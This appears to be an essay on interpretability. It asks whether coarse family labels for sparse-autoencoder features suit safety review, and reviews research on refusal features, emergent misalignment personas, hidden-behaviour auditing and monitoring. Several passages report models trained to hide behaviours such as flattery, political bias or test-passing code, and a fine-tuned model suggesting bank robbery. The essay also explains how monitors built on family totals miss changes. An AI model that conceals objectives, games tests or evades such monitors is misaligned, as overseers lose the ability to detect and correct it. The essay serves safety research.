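Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet how to make methamphetamine and supplied "I" as the first word of its answer. They then used attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a particular next word, to see why the model would continue with "cannot". A general harm feature, which is active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse, contributed the most.

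One feature seems to help the model refuse, while clamping another, the scam email feature, made the model produce harmful text. The label "harmful content" fits both. Turning down the whole family to make the model safer might also weaken its refusals.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) gives further evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate inside a model. Chat models add a few fixed tokens after the user's instruction. Activations at the end of the instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, while activations at the added tokens cluster by whether the model refuses. Removing the added tokens reduced refusals of harmful requests.

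| Model | Refusals with the added tokens | Refusals without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 Instruct 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

Clustering requests by harmfulness and by refusal did not always give closely matching results, so a model may recognise a request as harmful and still comply. In a task designed to separate the harmfulness and refusal directions, steering along them had opposite effects. They are easy to confuse in other settings because steering along the harmfulness direction can also cause refusals. The study supports the distinction, but these directions are not SAE features, so it does not show how a dictionary would divide them.

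Even "refusal" can be too simple a label for a reader to predict what amplifying the features will do. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that amplifying refusal features made a model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around its safety training. It also lowered the model's scores on several general benchmarks, including on harmless inputs with no apparent connection to refusal.

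### Flawed code and talk about security

Claude 3 Sonnet has separate features for code errors, security vulnerabilities and backdoors. The code error feature was active on a variable misspelled as "rihgt", on similar mistakes in three programming languages, and on division by zero. It was not active on misspellings in English prose. The vulnerability feature is active on insecure code, and the backdoor feature is active on discussions of backdoors.

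A label such as "problems in code" would group the features for ordinary errors and vulnerabilities, and probably leave out the one for backdoors. "Computer security" would cover vulnerabilities and backdoors but leave out ordinary errors. Either label can hide the important difference between accidental and deliberate flaws. A division by zero is usually an accident, a vulnerability may be one too, and a backdoor is usually deliberate.

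Steering confirmed that the features have different effects. Clamping the code error feature high made the model report an error in correct code, while clamping it to a large negative value made the model predict what some faulty code would have output without its bug. Clamping the vulnerability feature made the model write insecure code.

The difference between flawed code and discussion of flaws is harder to recover. Templeton and colleagues say that some features respond both to code with vulnerabilities and to abstract discussion of them, so a security lecture and an insecure program can activate the same feature, whatever its label. The backdoor feature also responded to discussion of backdoors, but it made the model write a working example of one.

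To find the vulnerability feature, the researchers trained a simple classifier that used the features' activity to tell secure programs from insecure ones in a small set. Adding articles about insecure programs to that set could test whether a feature, or a whole family, distinguishes insecure code from writing about it.

### Fiction, sarcasm and sincere intent

Claude 3 Sonnet has one feature for sycophantic praise and another for sarcastic praise. The first is active on flattery of emperors and masters, and the second on insults such as telling someone that their brain is too big for their head. "Praise" would be an accurate topical label for both, but it would hide whether the speaker means it. The researchers report a steering result only for the sycophantic feature, so their results don't show that the two features affect the model differently.

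*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad answers, such as insecure code or incorrect advice about car maintenance. The resulting models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, a problem called emergent misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

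To find the cause, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They compared each feature's average activity on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept 1,000 features that had become much more active. They then added each feature's decoder direction to the original model's activations and chose the ten that most strongly caused misaligned answers while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. Steering in the opposite direction reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

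The strongest feature is active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Many of the others concern sarcasm, including bad advice given as a joke. The researchers call the toxic feature and the main sarcasm features misaligned personas. These are some of their findings about related features:

| Feature | What activates it | Finding |
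|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | Speech by morally questionable characters | Steering increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors |
| Sarcasm and satire | Sarcasm in reported speech | Steering could cause factual errors |
| Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic lines by fictional characters | Had the strongest effect on satirical or absurd answers |
| Understatement | Stories that play down events | Tended to be active after training on subtly wrong advice |

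If these features shared a single label such as "misaligned personas", a reviewer who saw the family become active would know that something was wrong but not whether to expect criminal suggestions, false statements or absurd jokes. The reviewer would also lose clues about the training data, because obviously wrong advice tended to activate the two sarcasm features, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate the understatement feature.

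Clustering could easily have grouped the persona features into one family, because their decoder directions are more alike than those of random features, although Wang and colleagues conclude that the features are not equivalent. They did not test a family label, so everything else about the family is inferred from single features.

A purely topical label would have been worse, because it would have hidden that some of the ten features matter for safety at all. Two of them, "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative", can each make GPT-4o give misaligned answers, but a reviewer would probably file them under literature and ignore them.

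The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, although the model scored zero on the main misalignment test.

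These results call for caution because the researchers already knew what misbehaviour to look for, had prompts that produced it, and could compare the model before and after a short period of training. They also say they have a limited understanding of how the features lead to behaviour. The comparison of absurd answers with the sarcasm-in-fiction feature used one training run per dataset.

A later study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), found similar features in other models. It compared four open-weight models before and after fine-tuning on misaligned data. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active, while features for safety and the assistant's identity became less active. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and reduced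 the rate in misaligned models almost to its original level.

They also searched a million web documents for text connected with the features that had these effects, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful acts. Models therefore seem to learn some of the characters they later imitate from fiction, so it is risky to dismiss a family because it is labelled "fiction".

### Ordinary and hazardous biology

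Claude 3 Sonnet has a cluster of immunology features and also has a feature that is active on text about developing biological weapons. If one family labelled "infectious disease" contained all of them, a monitor built on that family would not distinguish a question about a flu vaccine from one about a weapon. The label "biological weapons" would preserve the distinction, but only if the clustering had already put the weapons feature in a separate family.

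A narrow label still leaves out the writer's purpose. The strongest examples for the weapons feature include text that reads like a warning about the threat, and defensive research uses much of the same vocabulary as an attempt to cause harm. Unlike the persona features, this pair has no published comparison of steering effects. The only evidence is the texts that activate each feature, and we can infer little from them about whether the model is giving dangerous help.

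### Encoded text

A family label about encodings would hide which Base64 feature responds to strings that decode to readable text. Unlike the distinction between producing and refusing harm, this one would probably stay hidden even if the label described the features' effects, because those effects are similar. The researchers found the difference directly by decoding the features' examples, but the effect of a family label is inferred. A reviewer interested in hidden content would have to examine what the strings contain.

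### How detailed are existing safety labels?

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on five layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, to catalogue safety features in more detail. The April 2026 revision of their catalogue has 1,758 features in four domains: pornography, politics, violence and terror. The pornography domain has 309 features, divided into subcategories.

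To choose features, they wrote pairs of queries that were as similar as possible except that one lacked the concept of interest. If a feature is active on $n_C$ of the $n$ queries with the concept and on $n_D$ of the queries without it, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{n_C}{n_C+n_D}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{n_C}{n}$$

A feature that is active on 60 of 100 queries about violence and on 10 of their counterparts has a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.60. The researchers kept features that exceeded a threshold on both.

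Pairs of queries that share wording and format but differ in whether they contain violence are a good test of a feature's subject, but they don't test stance. A feature for threats and a feature for condemnations of violence could both pass, since both would become inactive when the violence is removed. To separate them, the pairs would need to keep the violence and change the speaker's attitude toward it.

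Weng and colleagues checked the labels by asking a language model to predict, from the label alone, which segments of a text activate the feature. The correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged 0.33 for the best of three labelling models, and about 80% of that model's labels exceeded 0.2, the researchers' threshold for considering a feature's behaviour interpretable. That threshold is low, so a reader should probably trust the domain more than the detailed label.

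The amount of detail also depends on how the SAE is trained. These are results for SAEs with 20,480 features each, all trained on the same part of layer 17:

| Features active at once | Safety features found | Average correlation of their labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 366 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 1,160 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 775 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 264 | 0.38 |
| 2,000 | 0 | None to score |

The limit of 200 gave the most safety features and, for pornography, the most detailed categories, but its labels had the lowest average score. The limit of 1,000 gave fewer features and coarser labels. Some distinctions can therefore be missing before anyone sorts the features into families.

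Other catalogues use simpler categories. *ConceptGuard* (2025) sorts features by the ten prompts that activate each most strongly. A GPT model generated the categories, which are illegal and dangerous activities (131 features), hate speech and discrimination (87), privacy and data security (74), misinformation (70), and mental health and user safety (34), with 27 features left uncategorised. A feature can belong to several categories, which suits content such as a scam email that involves both crime and false claims. But categories based on prompts describe what a feature responds to, so they can't show whether it makes the model more likely to help or to refuse.

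*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) uses an even coarser division, in which a language model reads each feature's Neuronpedia description and decides whether the feature is related to safety. Under its instructions, violence, deception, privacy leaks, refusals and moral judgement all count as related. This shortens a long list quickly, but it gives harmful content and the refusal of it the same label. It also depends entirely on the original description, so a misdescribed feature would probably go unnoticed.

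*SAFER* (2025) describes a method for finding safety-related features in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The method selects features whose activity differs strongly between the preferred and the rejected answer to a prompt, then keeps those that GPT-4o scores highest for relevance to safety. The first step uses the size of the difference and ignores its sign, so it would select, for example, both a feature that is more active by 3 on preferred answers and one that is more active by 3 on rejected answers. If both are then labelled "safety-related", readers can't tell from the label which feature is more active on which kind of answer, although the sign would have shown this.

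*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) provides a more detailed vocabulary of 54 safety concepts, drawn from three existing datasets. It separates threats of violence from intent to kill, and fraud from impersonation. It also has concepts for the target and for types of interaction by the user and the model. The list is meant to help study how people judge AI output rather than to sort features, but someone labelling a family could use it to record more than the topic.

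A family label could also have a second part describing effects. *SAGE* (2025) mentions a recent approach that interprets features by both the inputs that activate them and their influence on the output. The general harm feature might then be labelled "drugs, theft and abuse; contributes to refusals", and the scam email feature "scam emails; makes the model write them". Both would still belong to a family about harmful content, but a reader would know not to treat them alike. If the members of a family have different effects, the second part of its label would have to list those effects.

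### When a coarse label is better

Coarse labels also have advantages for safety work. If Gerasimov and colleagues' results for a synthetic model also hold for safety features, a family label could still apply after the dictionary is retrained, even if its members' labels no longer do. This is an inference, because the experiment did not study safety.

A group can also cover a concept that no single feature captures. Suppose five features each respond to a different 15% of harmful messages, and each is wrongly active on a different 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, a reviewer who followed only one feature would catch 15 harmful messages, miss 85, and get 999 false alarms. With all five features, the reviewer would catch 75 and get 4,995 false alarms. About 1.5% of the alarms would be correct in both cases.

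In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues used SAE features as inputs to classifiers for safety-critical tasks. These classifiers achieved macro F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for each class) above 0.8, outperforming classifiers based on the model's raw activations or on word counts. But a classifier learns how to use each feature, whereas a family label treats all its members alike, so the result supports reading features together more than it supports giving them one label.

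The persona features also support coarse reading. Wang and colleagues found that no fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern caused by any single feature. Monitoring only the toxic persona feature would therefore have given an incomplete picture of what a model might do. A family labelled "misaligned personas" would have grouped the relevant features, but a reviewer would still have needed to see which of them were active.

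## When does a reader have to go below the family label?

A family label that leaves out stance, purpose or effect can still help a safety reviewer decide which features to read. The amount of reading this saves and the number of features of concern the reviewer misses depend mainly on how those features are spread across the families.

### The cost of reading families first

In this invented example, a dictionary has 10 million features, grouped into 10,000 families of 1,000. Of these features, 100 are of concern, spread evenly over 20 families with five in each.

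| What the reviewer reads | Readings | Features of concern found |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature | 10,000,000 | 100 |
| All family labels, then the right 20 families | 30,000 | 100 |
| All family labels, then only 16 of the 20 | 26,000 | 80 |
| All family labels, then 500 families, including 19 of the 20 | 510,000 | 95 |

At a minute per reading, the second plan takes 500 hours, or about three months of work, while reading every feature takes more than 80 years. The third plan misses 20 features, and the reviewer has no sign that anything is missing. Opening 100 of the remaining 9,984 families at random to check would take another 100,000 readings, with only a 4% chance of including any of the four families the reviewer overlooked.

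Recognising even 16 of the 20 families may be optimistic, because five dangerous features among a family's 1,000 members have little influence on its label. If a labelling model writes the label from 40 randomly chosen members, the chance that the sample includes any of the five is about 18%. If the 100 features were in 100 different families, the chance of including a family's one dangerous feature would be 4%. A reviewer will therefore recognise a family mostly when its whole subject is alarming, as with biological weapons, and will tend to overlook a few dangerous features in a harmless-looking family.

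By comparison, opening a family unnecessarily wastes only 1,000 readings, a ten-thousandth of the dictionary, so a reviewer who is unsure about a label should usually open the family.

Subfamilies could further reduce the reading needed to open a family. Suppose each family divides into 20 subfamilies of 50, and the five features of concern are all in one of them. The reviewer then reads 20 labels and 50 features instead of 1,000 features. But each level gives the reviewer another chance to miss relevant features. If the reviewer recognises 80% of the right families and then 80% of the right subfamilies, they find only 64 of the 100 features.

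All these figures assume that the dictionary contains the features of concern and that a reader would recognise them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in a synthetic test. Real models may differ, but opening more families can't reveal a feature that isn't in the dictionary.

### How a family total hides one member

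A reviewer may also want to monitor a model in use, and one number per family seems a convenient summary. Suppose that each of the 1,000 features in a family is active on one token in 100,000, always at the same strength. Over a million tokens, each is active about 10 times. If one of them becomes ten times as common, the family's total changes by a factor of

$$\frac{999 \times 10 + 100}{1{,}000 \times 10} = 1.009$$

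| Measure over a million tokens | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all members' activity | 10,000 | 10,090 | 0.9% |
| Sum of the strongest member's activity on each token | 9,950 | 10,039 | 0.9% |
| Activity of the changed member | 10 | 100 | 900% |

If the features activate independently, chance typically moves the family's total by about 100, so nobody would notice a rise of 90. Chance moves a single member's count by only about 3, so the same rise is obvious there. A longer sample would reduce the noise in the total, but a small shift in what users ask about could still easily change the total by 1%.

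Taking the maximum over members on each token doesn't solve the problem, because two members are rarely active on the same token, so the maximum usually equals the sum. The maximum is useful for spotting unusually large activations. If members normally have activations between 1 and 5, a single activation of 50 stands out in a list of maximums but hardly affects a total over a million tokens.

Tracking members separately catches the change and takes little extra compute or memory. The SAE has to compute the activations anyway, and 10 million counts take up about 40 megabytes at four bytes each. The main difficulty is false alarms. A feature with an expected count of 10 reaches 25 by chance about once in 21,000 cases, which would mean about 470 false alarms across the dictionary. An alarm set at 40 would almost never go off by chance, and the changed feature would still trigger it. One long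 article can activate the same feature dozens of times, so it would be safer to count conversations in which a feature activates than tokens. Families are still useful for displaying the results, because a reviewer can go through 30 alarms faster if related ones are together.

Another option is to group the inputs and leave the features separate, as in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026). One of its measures, the Hamming distance, counts the features that are active on one input but not on the other. If two messages differ only in which member of a family they activate, their family totals may be identical, but their Hamming distance is 2. The paper also considers distances that include activation strength, which keep more information but are more sensitive to noise.

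### Known and unknown concerns

A reviewer who can already name the concern may not need to read the dictionary at all. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish acting on known concepts, such as detecting requests for help with a crime, from discovering unknown ones, such as finding out what undesirable behaviours a model has. They argue that SAEs are much better suited to discovery, and that most of the disappointing results with SAEs come from tasks with known concepts.

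Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one of those results in 2025. They wanted to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a chat model, using about 4,000 training prompts. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to harmful prompts and made some dangerous-looking prompts innocuous, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used different datasets and jailbreaks.

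A linear probe on the model's activations scored 0.999 on the final test, where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one. The best single feature couldn't fully separate even the training prompts. A classifier that combined about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the final test. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of that gap. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on the final test than probes trained on the original activations, so some of the information was missing from the SAE.

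Taking each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt generally gave the best results, since it keeps one revealing phrase from being averaged away. Reading the activations at the token that ends the user's turn worked about as well, probably because the model gathers information about the whole prompt there.

A family total gives every member the same weight, so it would probably do worse than the 20-feature classifier. Someone who can name a concern and collect good examples of it should therefore start with a probe. The DeepMind team itself cut back its work on SAEs. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes a move towards methods that researchers can test on concrete tasks.

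Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment was a poor test of SAEs, because even a perfect dictionary might not beat an ordinary probe. He thinks interpretability is most valuable when researchers know what concerns them but can't collect examples that isolate it. For example, one model may give the answers it represents as correct, while another gives the answers people already believe, and the two will match whenever people are right. A reader would have to examine the features behind those answers to tell the models apart, because a family labelled "correct answers" could easily contain features of both kinds. Another commenter doubted that this situation would arise often if researchers put enough effort into creating the data.

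When a concern is not known in advance, a reader may need to know exactly what a feature covers. Peng, Movva and colleagues give an example from earlier work in which a language model writes a couplet that rhymes "grab it" with "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. They point out that this would have been hard to establish with a feature for all animals. A reviewer who saw only that an "animals" family was active would have the same difficulty.

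A feature can also matter for reasons unrelated to its label. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded by detecting punctuation. Most safety reviewers would have skipped a family labelled "punctuation". SAEs are not the only way to find such flaws, since Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simpler methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*.

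### How auditors search features

No published study seems to have compared family-first auditing with feature-first auditing. Comparing 30,000 readings with 10 million is also unfair, because auditors who work with single features don't read the whole dictionary. They first make a shortlist based on activity or effect, as Wang and colleagues did to find the persona features in GPT-4o. To improve on this, reading families first would have to find things that such a shortlist misses, or find the same things with less work.

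*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how auditors use features. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and then trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of several tools.

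The SAE tool ran the model on 50 general prompts and listed the 50 most active features at every token. A language model then judged whether the features at each token shared a theme, and the tool discarded tokens where they did not. The features at each token are, in effect, a temporary family. The researchers chose the cut-off by trial and error, because a low one let through too much noise and a high one discarded too many useful tokens. The filter could also discard an important feature that is active among unrelated ones.

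Overall, the SAE tool helped the agent little. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which needed no access to the model's activations. The SAE tool did help in some cases. On one of the models hostile to AI regulation, the agent's success rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 after the tool listed features about AI governance and criticism of government. Three other tools did better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes.

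In this case, labels about a broad subject were enough, because the agent could work out from them what to ask about. Even a specific label was not enough in another case, where a model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. The tool listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Opening a family therefore helps only if the reader can use the features inside it to design a test of the model.

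Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier game in which human auditors searched for a model's hidden objective, and three of four teams discovered that the model was exploiting its reward system. Marks, who worked on that study, later wrote that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs in that game.

These results don't rule out SAEs for frontier models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, and behaviours planted this way may leave clearer traces than those that emerge on their own. A more capable agent might also make better use of the features. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that Anthropic was already using its own agents to help audit models such as Claude 4.

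### Signs that a family needs opening

If a family's members affect the output differently, a shared label is a poor guide to what the model will do. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes a way to look for such differences without running any text. The method uses the weights of the SAE and the model to list the ten tokens each feature promotes most. A list counts as coherent if its tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and the feature's effect is concentrated on a few tokens.

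If a family labelled "household chemicals" has 990 members that promote words about cleaning and ten that promote words about explosives, the reviewer should read those ten first.

Liu and Deng checked their method by switching off features with coherent lists and comparable features without them. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, switching off the feature with a coherent list had a larger effect on the score of the token at the top of its list. But only about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma 2 models had coherent lists, and that figure depends on the thresholds. A feature without a coherent list may still matter, for example by changing which earlier tokens the next layer uses. To find out what such a feature does, the reviewer has to change its activity and compare the outputs.

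Sibling tests give a second reason to look below the family label. If a judge can tell a family's members apart by their individual labels, the reviewer should read those labels whenever the distinction matters. If the judge can't, the members may still differ in when they are active. Two features with the same label that are rarely active on the same text must differ in some way, and someone should compare their examples.

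Changes between versions of a model are another sign that a reader needs to look below the family label. If both versions can share a dictionary, the reader can find the features whose activity on the same prompts changed most, then look at the individual features in their families. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o showed this kind of change.

Unrelated models are harder to compare because each normally needs its own dictionary. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained a shared dictionary of about 65,000 features on four models. To add a fifth model, they kept the features fixed and fitted only a new decoder direction for each feature. They then trained a second SAE on the part of the new model's activations that the shared features could not reconstruct.

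For Qwen 2.5 7B, the shared features left 73% of the variation unexplained. When Wu and Che planted hidden objectives in two models, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, the relevant feature ranked first in the second dictionary in all six runs. A reviewer who read only the shared dictionary's families would probably have missed these objectives. The second dictionary's features have no labels from earlier audits, so each needs its own explanation and check.

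In the same study, reading a group of features together was sometimes enough. The second dictionary for Qwen had a cluster of features about emergency powers, media suspensions and law and order. Steering along the cluster changed how the model framed political questions but had no effect on 100 unrelated prompts. Wu and Che stress that the cluster is unusual only compared with their other four models.

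The last sign is a member that nobody can explain. If a feature is active on some texts that fit its label but inactive on others that look just the same, either the label is incomplete or the feature has a gap caused by absorption. Reading its siblings may show which. Absorption is the likely cause if a narrower sibling is active on the texts the feature misses. If no sibling is active on them, the reviewer may need an expert.

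### Where experts add most

Writing ordinary labels is a poor use of expert time. In *automating interpretability with agents*, human experts with the full set of Neuronpedia tools scored worse at explaining features than both EleutherAI's automated pipeline and an AI agent. But tests that favour broad labels may undervalue a precise explanation.

Experts are more useful on features that labelling models disagree about and that noticeably affect the output. The 20 families in the earlier example have 20,000 features in all, so an expert who spent 15 minutes on each would need 5,000 hours. If two labelling models agree on 18,000 of them, and only 200 of the other 2,000 noticeably change the output when switched off, reading those 200 would take 50 hours. These numbers are invented too. But two models can make the same mistake, as they easily could with the three Base64 features, so the expert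 should also look at some siblings that have identical labels but are active on different texts.

An expert's most valuable contribution may be a test that others can repeat. Once Chen had recognised the encoded spaces, a program could decode the examples of every feature in the family, including those that no expert had time to read. Peng, Movva and colleagues make a related point about discovery in general. After a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label texts for that concept directly and no longer need the feature. With enough labelled texts, they could also train a linear probe for the concept, which a monitor could use without the feature or its family.
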